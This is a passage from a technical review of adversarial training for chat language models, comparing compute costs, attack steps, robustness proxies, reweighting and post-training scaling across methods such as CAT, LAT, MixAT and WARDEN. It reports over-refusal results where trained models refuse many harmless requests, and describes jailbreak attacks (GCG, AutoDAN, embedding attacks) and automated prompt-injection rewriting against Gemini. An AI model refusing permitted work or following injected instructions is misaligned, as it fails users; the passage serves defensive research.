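Here b is the number of harmful examples per batch (64) and U is the number of training updates (360). Each example needs K forward passes for the attack and two for the training loss, one on the safe answer and one on the harmful answer. The factor of 2 accounts for the backward pass that matches each forward pass. The total is 552,960 passes with K = 10 and 138,240 with K = 1, so a tenfold reduction in attack steps reduces the total only fourfold.

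The count leaves out the frozen copy of the model that CAPO's preference loss uses for comparison. That copy always receives the original prompts, so its outputs never change, and a developer can compute them once and store them. Recomputing them at every update would add 46,080 forward passes regardless of K, so the reduction from using one step would shrink to a factor of 3.25.

The saving from using one attack step instead of ten is even smaller for CAT, because seven-eighths of each batch is ordinary chat that is not attacked. By the same kind of count, CAT needs 234,000 passes with ten steps and 121,680 with one, a reduction of less than half.

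Counting passes treats every pass as equally expensive. He and colleagues estimate arithmetic operations instead, which takes into account that a gradient for the weights costs more than a gradient for a perturbation. Their formula for LAT, after collecting terms, is

$$\text{operations}\approx NT\,\big[\,2K(1+\rho)+14\,\big],$$

where N is the number of weights, T is the number of tokens and ρ is the share of the layers that the backward pass has to cross to reach the perturbed activations. The 14 covers the weight update and the forward passes outside the attack. They attacked Llama 3.1 8B at the fourth of its 32 layers, which makes ρ about 0.84. With K = 8, the attack contributes 29.5 of the 43.5 units in the brackets, or roughly two-thirds. Reducing K to 1 would cut the total by 59%, and doubling it to 16 would raise the total by 68%.

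One method reduces the computation in each attack step by searching for the perturbation on a pruned copy of the model, called a surrogate. Most of a transformer's weights are in its MLP blocks, which contain thousands of neurons per layer. The method scores each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, then summing the absolute values over a sample of training data. It removes the lowest-scoring quarter of neurons, runs the eight attack steps on the pruned copy, and trains the full model on the resulting perturbation.

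On a film-review classifier built from Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, pruning the lowest-scoring quarter of the neurons saved about 20% of the computation and raised the GCG attack's success rate from 26% to 33%. Pruning half of them raised it to 89%. Pruning a random quarter raised it to 95%, because the attack found on such a copy no longer worked on the full model. On a spam-detection task, pruning the lowest-scoring quarter lowered GCG's success rate from 26% to 8%.

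The complete method also trains a small added module instead of all the weights. Across three models it used 29.6% fewer operations per update than LAT, but GCG's success rate rose from 2% to 15% on Llama, from 10% to 26% on Qwen and from 14% to 33% on Pythia. The Llama estimate matches what the formula gives with no pruning, so the saving on that model seems to come from the weight update needing less computation. Halving K from 8 to 4 in otherwise unchanged LAT would be simpler and would save 34% by the same formula, so a surrogate is worth using only if it does better than this.

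Text attacks lengthen training far more than a few embedding steps do. MixAT, the method in *MIXAT*, paraphrases harmful requests using persuasion techniques and runs CAT's embedding attack on top of the paraphrase in about half of the batches. In one version, Dékány and colleagues replaced a tenth of the training samples with GCG attacks of 100 steps each, which raised the training time for Zephyr-7B on one GPU from just over two hours to 16. The share of 40 requests on which at least one attack succeeded fell from 15% to 7.5% for Zephyr and from 25% to 15% for Llama 3 8B. Compliance on XSTest fell by 18 points for Zephyr but rose by 8 for Llama, so the stronger attack had no consistent effect on over-refusal.

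Preparing all the text attacks in advance on the original model takes less computation, but it weakens the defence. On Llama 3, 52.5% of the requests were then broken by at least one attack, compared with 25% when MixAT generated attacks during training. PATCHER also saves computation by reusing one weight attack for many updates, but it still refreshes the attack from time to time.

### Cheap proxies for robustness

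Fully evaluating every checkpoint can take more computation than the training, so developers use less demanding tests to choose which checkpoints to evaluate fully. The loss under an embedding attack is a natural choice because it takes so little computation to measure. The main evidence for using it is that Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between this loss and GCG loss, apparently across only four models.

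With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.68 to almost 1. The evidence supports a positive relationship but not a precise estimate of its strength.

A correlation this high also doesn't guarantee that the proxy ranks similar checkpoints correctly. Suppose four models have continuous-attack losses of 1, 5, 5.5 and 10, and GCG losses of 1, 5.5, 5 and 10. The correlation is 0.99, but the proxy ranks the two middle models in the wrong order. The four real models were all versions of Gemma-2B trained with CAPO, so the relationship may not hold across training methods.

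Hu and colleagues used proxies, which they describe as similar to those in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (2025), to decide which models to test with their full set of attacks. This is a reasonable way to discard weak models, but depending on the proxy, it can miss a whole class of failures. Screening their CAT version of Llama 3 with embedding attacks alone could easily have missed its weakness to diffusion-written prompts.

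They also report that they tuned every setting on the CAT baseline and then used the same settings for Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT). If anything, that should favour the baseline, which would make DAT's better results more convincing. But the settings they list for the two methods differ in more than the longer attack on Qwen. On Llama 3, DAT had half of CAT's learning rate, half its batch size and nearly twice its weight on the retain loss (0.45 against 0.25). The two Llama models complied with the same share of XSTest prompts, and DAT's higher retain-loss weight may be part of the reason.

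Proxies for utility deserve the same suspicion. MMLU takes little compute and is almost always available, but sending the model a few hundred harmless requests through the chat template takes little more and catches much of the over-refusal that MMLU misses.

### Changing the attack during training

With a fixed K, every example gets the same number of attack steps throughout training. This can be more than necessary early on, when a short attack already succeeds, and may be too few later.

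The simplest schedule raises the number of attack steps, K, as training goes on. Wang and colleagues instead controlled how close each attack came to finishing its search, which made image classifiers more robust. A likely reason is that the same number of steps can finish the attack on one image but leave it half done on another.

In their version of R2D2 for text classifiers, He et al. raised the number of GCG steps from 11 in the first round to a planned 32 in the eighth. They stopped after four to seven rounds, depending on the model and their compute budget, so the longest attacks had between 20 and 29 steps. They used R2D2 as a baseline for their own method, so the results don't show whether the rising schedule was better than a constant number of steps.

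Friendly Adversarial Training (2020), a method for image classifiers, adjusts the number of attack steps for each image. It stops the attack as soon as the model misclassifies the image, or a small fixed number of steps later, so K becomes the maximum number of steps. For example, with K = 10 and one extra step, the attack runs for three steps on an image the model first misclassifies after two, and for nine steps on an image that takes eight. The model therefore trains on examples just across its decision boundary instead of the most damaging ones within the radius, and the attacks get longer as it becomes more robust.

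Adversarial training for chat models could stop each attack once the harmful answer reaches a chosen probability. This would save computation on prompts that are easy to attack and avoid very extreme perturbations. However, training would no longer approximate the worst case, so the final test would have to use much longer attacks.

### Stopping the training early

Stopping an attack early limits how hard each example is, while stopping training early limits how many times the weights change. Training length varies widely. Dékány and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B for 100 updates with LAT, 300 with MixAT and 760 with CAT. A run with a larger K but fewer updates may therefore change a model less than one with a smaller K and many updates.

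Early stopping needs two measurements on held-out data. One is robustness under an attack with at least as many steps as the training attack, as in the image experiments of Gowal and colleagues. For a chat model, the other should be compliance with harmless requests. In the Adversarial Self-Distillation run on Qwen, a stopping rule based on MMLU would have let training continue long after compliance had collapsed.

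A simple rule is to stop training when compliance reaches the floor, or when robustness has not improved by more than the noise over several checks, and then go back to the best checkpoint that met the floor. The chosen checkpoint will look slightly better than it is because some of its lead over the others is luck, which is another reason to finish with a fresh test.

### Retain data and KL penalties

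Retain losses counteract the attack's side effects, so their weight is as much a part of training intensity as K is. The type of retain loss also matters. Training on ordinary answers teaches the model new responses, which may differ in style or quality from its own, while a KL penalty only trains it to keep behaving as it did.

Hu and colleagues chose the KL penalty for both CAT and DAT after preliminary tests suggested it gave a better balance. Without CAT's loss cut-offs, the penalty was the main limit on how much training could change the model.

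Dékány and colleagues retrained LAT on Zephyr-7B with two kinds of retain loss and got very different models. The last column shows how many of 40 harmful requests had at least one of seven kinds of attack succeed.

| Training of Zephyr-7B | MMLU | ARC-Easy | XSTest compliance | Broken by any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 81.0% | 98.8% | 100% |
| LAT, KL penalty | 55.4% | 50.3% | 93.2% | 97.5% |
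| LAT, ordinary answers | 22.9% | 31.7% | 38.4% | 52.5% |
| CAT | 54.5% | 78.2% | 50.0% | 67.5% |
| MixAT | 55.8% | 81.4% | 74.0% | 15.0% |

The KL version kept nearly all of its compliance and MMLU score, but it was almost as easy to break as the original. The version with ordinary answers was more robust but fell below chance on MMLU. The two runs may be at opposite ends of a trade-off between robustness and utility, since Dékány and colleagues found that LAT's utility dropped steeply as its robustness rose, which made it hard to tune. Comparing the versions at equal compliance would give better evidence of which retain loss is better. The KL version also lost 31 points on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, so a penalty that protects behaviour on its own set of prompts can still fail to protect other abilities.

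MixAT had better robustness and compliance than CAT here, using the same kind of embedding attack but with better starting points. The improvement is far larger than any from changing the number of attack steps, K, in the chat-model experiments so far.

### Giving hard examples more weight

Training normally averages the adversarial loss over a batch, so a few prompts on which the model still fails badly can disappear among many that it already refuses. In *WARDEN*, the method of Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, the attack stays the same and the hard examples count for more. The average becomes

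$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\Big[\lambda r+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\Big],$$

where L_i is the loss on example i, n is the number of examples, κ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, and r limits how far the weights on the examples may depart from equal. (The paper writes ε for r, but it has nothing to do with the attack radius.) Training then gives each example a weight proportional to exp(L_i/(λ+κ)).

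If four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3 and λ + κ is 10, the hard example (loss 3) gets 29% of the weight, slightly more than an equal share of 25%. If λ + κ is 1, it gets 71%. The limit r caps this weight at about 46% when r = 0.1, the value that gave the lowest attack success rate in one sweep.

Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of choosing λ: learning it gradually along with the model's weights, and solving for the best value at every update. They added the method to CAT, CAPO and MixAT without changing the number of attack steps. In the table, attack success is the average over direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN (a search that evolves readable jailbreak prompts) and GCG. Compliance is the share of 40 harmless commands that the model answered.

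| Model and base method | Choice of λ | Attack success | Compliance | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | Solved | 22.6% → 12.1% | 97.5% → 47.5% | 58.2% → 56.5% |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | Solved | 44.1% → 20.6% | 97.5% → 95.0% | 51.5% → 52.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | Learned | 6.3% → 0% | 100% → 65.0% | 64.2% → 63.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | Solved | 6.3% → 4.5% | 100% → 100% | 64.2% → 64.0% |
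| Llama 3 8B, MixAT | Learned | 3.1% → 1.3% | 90.0% → 100% | 63.5% → 63.5% |

Reweighting more than halved the attack success rate on Mistral with almost no loss of utility, but it made Zephyr refuse more than half of the harmless commands. The paper singles out Llama 3 when discussing over-refusal, although compliance dropped more on Zephyr. K, the radius and the length of training stayed the same, so reweighting alone was enough to make a usable model over-refuse.

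The reweighting strength, λ, needs to be chosen as carefully as any other setting. On Mistral with CAPO, holding λ fixed at 5 gave an average attack success rate of 53.6%, worse than the 44.1% without reweighting. Learning λ from that starting value gave 36.9%, and solving for it gave 20.6%. The tests did not include PAIR or XSTest, which have both exposed weaknesses in other adversarially trained models.

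### Adjusting a model after training

Some of the balance between safety and utility can wait until training is over. With LoRA, the change to the original weights W₀ is a separate adapter, the product of two small matrices A and B, so a developer can scale it afterwards:

$$W=W_0+\lambda AB.$$

Setting λ to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to 1 gives the trained one. (This λ is unrelated to WARDEN's.) If training lowered a weight from 2.0 to 1.6, λ = 0.5 would set it to 1.8.

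Dékány and colleagues tested λ values from 0 to 1.5, in steps of 0.25, on the MixAT and CAT versions of Zephyr-7B. Attacks succeeded less often as λ rose, and their success fell faster for MixAT. Utility held up well below 1 and improved slightly on some tasks, but it dropped a lot above 1 because the models over-refused. For MixAT, values between 0.5 and 1 kept good robustness with little loss of utility.

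Scaling the weight change is a useful first response to over-refusal because it produces a range of models from one training run, without further training. But it can only reach models on the straight line through the original and trained weights. If the training data taught the model to refuse blunt commands, a smaller λ weakens both that tendency and the protection against attacks. Each scaled model also needs its own robustness test, because behaviour doesn't change in proportion to the weights.

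During training, latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration (LATPC, 2025) compares activations on harmful and harmless prompts to find the dimensions most relevant to safety. It then attacks those dimensions by removing the refusal feature, much as ReFAT does. When the model is in use, a calibration of the embeddings is meant to reduce over-refusal. This lets a developer train fairly intensively and correct for over-refusal later, but the calibration has to distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones that resemble them, and an attacker may be able to exploit its mistakes.

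Other defences steer a model's activations towards safer answers at inference, and may do so in several small steps. K does not count these correction steps, which leave the weights unchanged and must be computed again for every answer. The use of 20 correction steps at inference therefore does not show whether training should use 20 attack steps.

### What published settings can tell a developer

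Copying the number of attack steps, K, from a paper is risky even when the model is the same. Xhonneux and colleagues give the radius for CAT on Gemma-2B and Phi-3-mini as 0.1 in their main text but 0.3 in their list of settings. Ten steps could search one of those regions much more thoroughly than the other. They also caution that they had limited computing resources and that a fuller search over the settings might find better trade-offs.

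Released code doesn't always determine training intensity either. In tests by Dékány and colleagues, at least one attack succeeded on 40% of requests against the LAT version of Llama 3 8B that Sheshadri and colleagues released. The figure was 67.5% for a version that Dékány and colleagues trained themselves with the public code. The retrained model also answered more harmless requests (84.4% on XSTest, compared with 63.6%), so the two training runs seem to have differed in intensity.

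Companies that train commercial models face a related problem, prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or email are meant to take over an assistant that reads them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes automated attacks that repeatedly rewrite these instructions to find ones that work. Google DeepMind fine-tuned Gemini on examples found this way to teach it to ignore the injected instruction and carry on with the user's task, and reports that this made the model more resistant without significantly affecting its performance on normal tasks. These attacks rewrite text and have no step size or radius in embedding space, so the number of rewriting rounds can't be converted into a value of K for CAT or LAT. A developer who wants to apply the same approach would still have to find where their own attack levels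 off.
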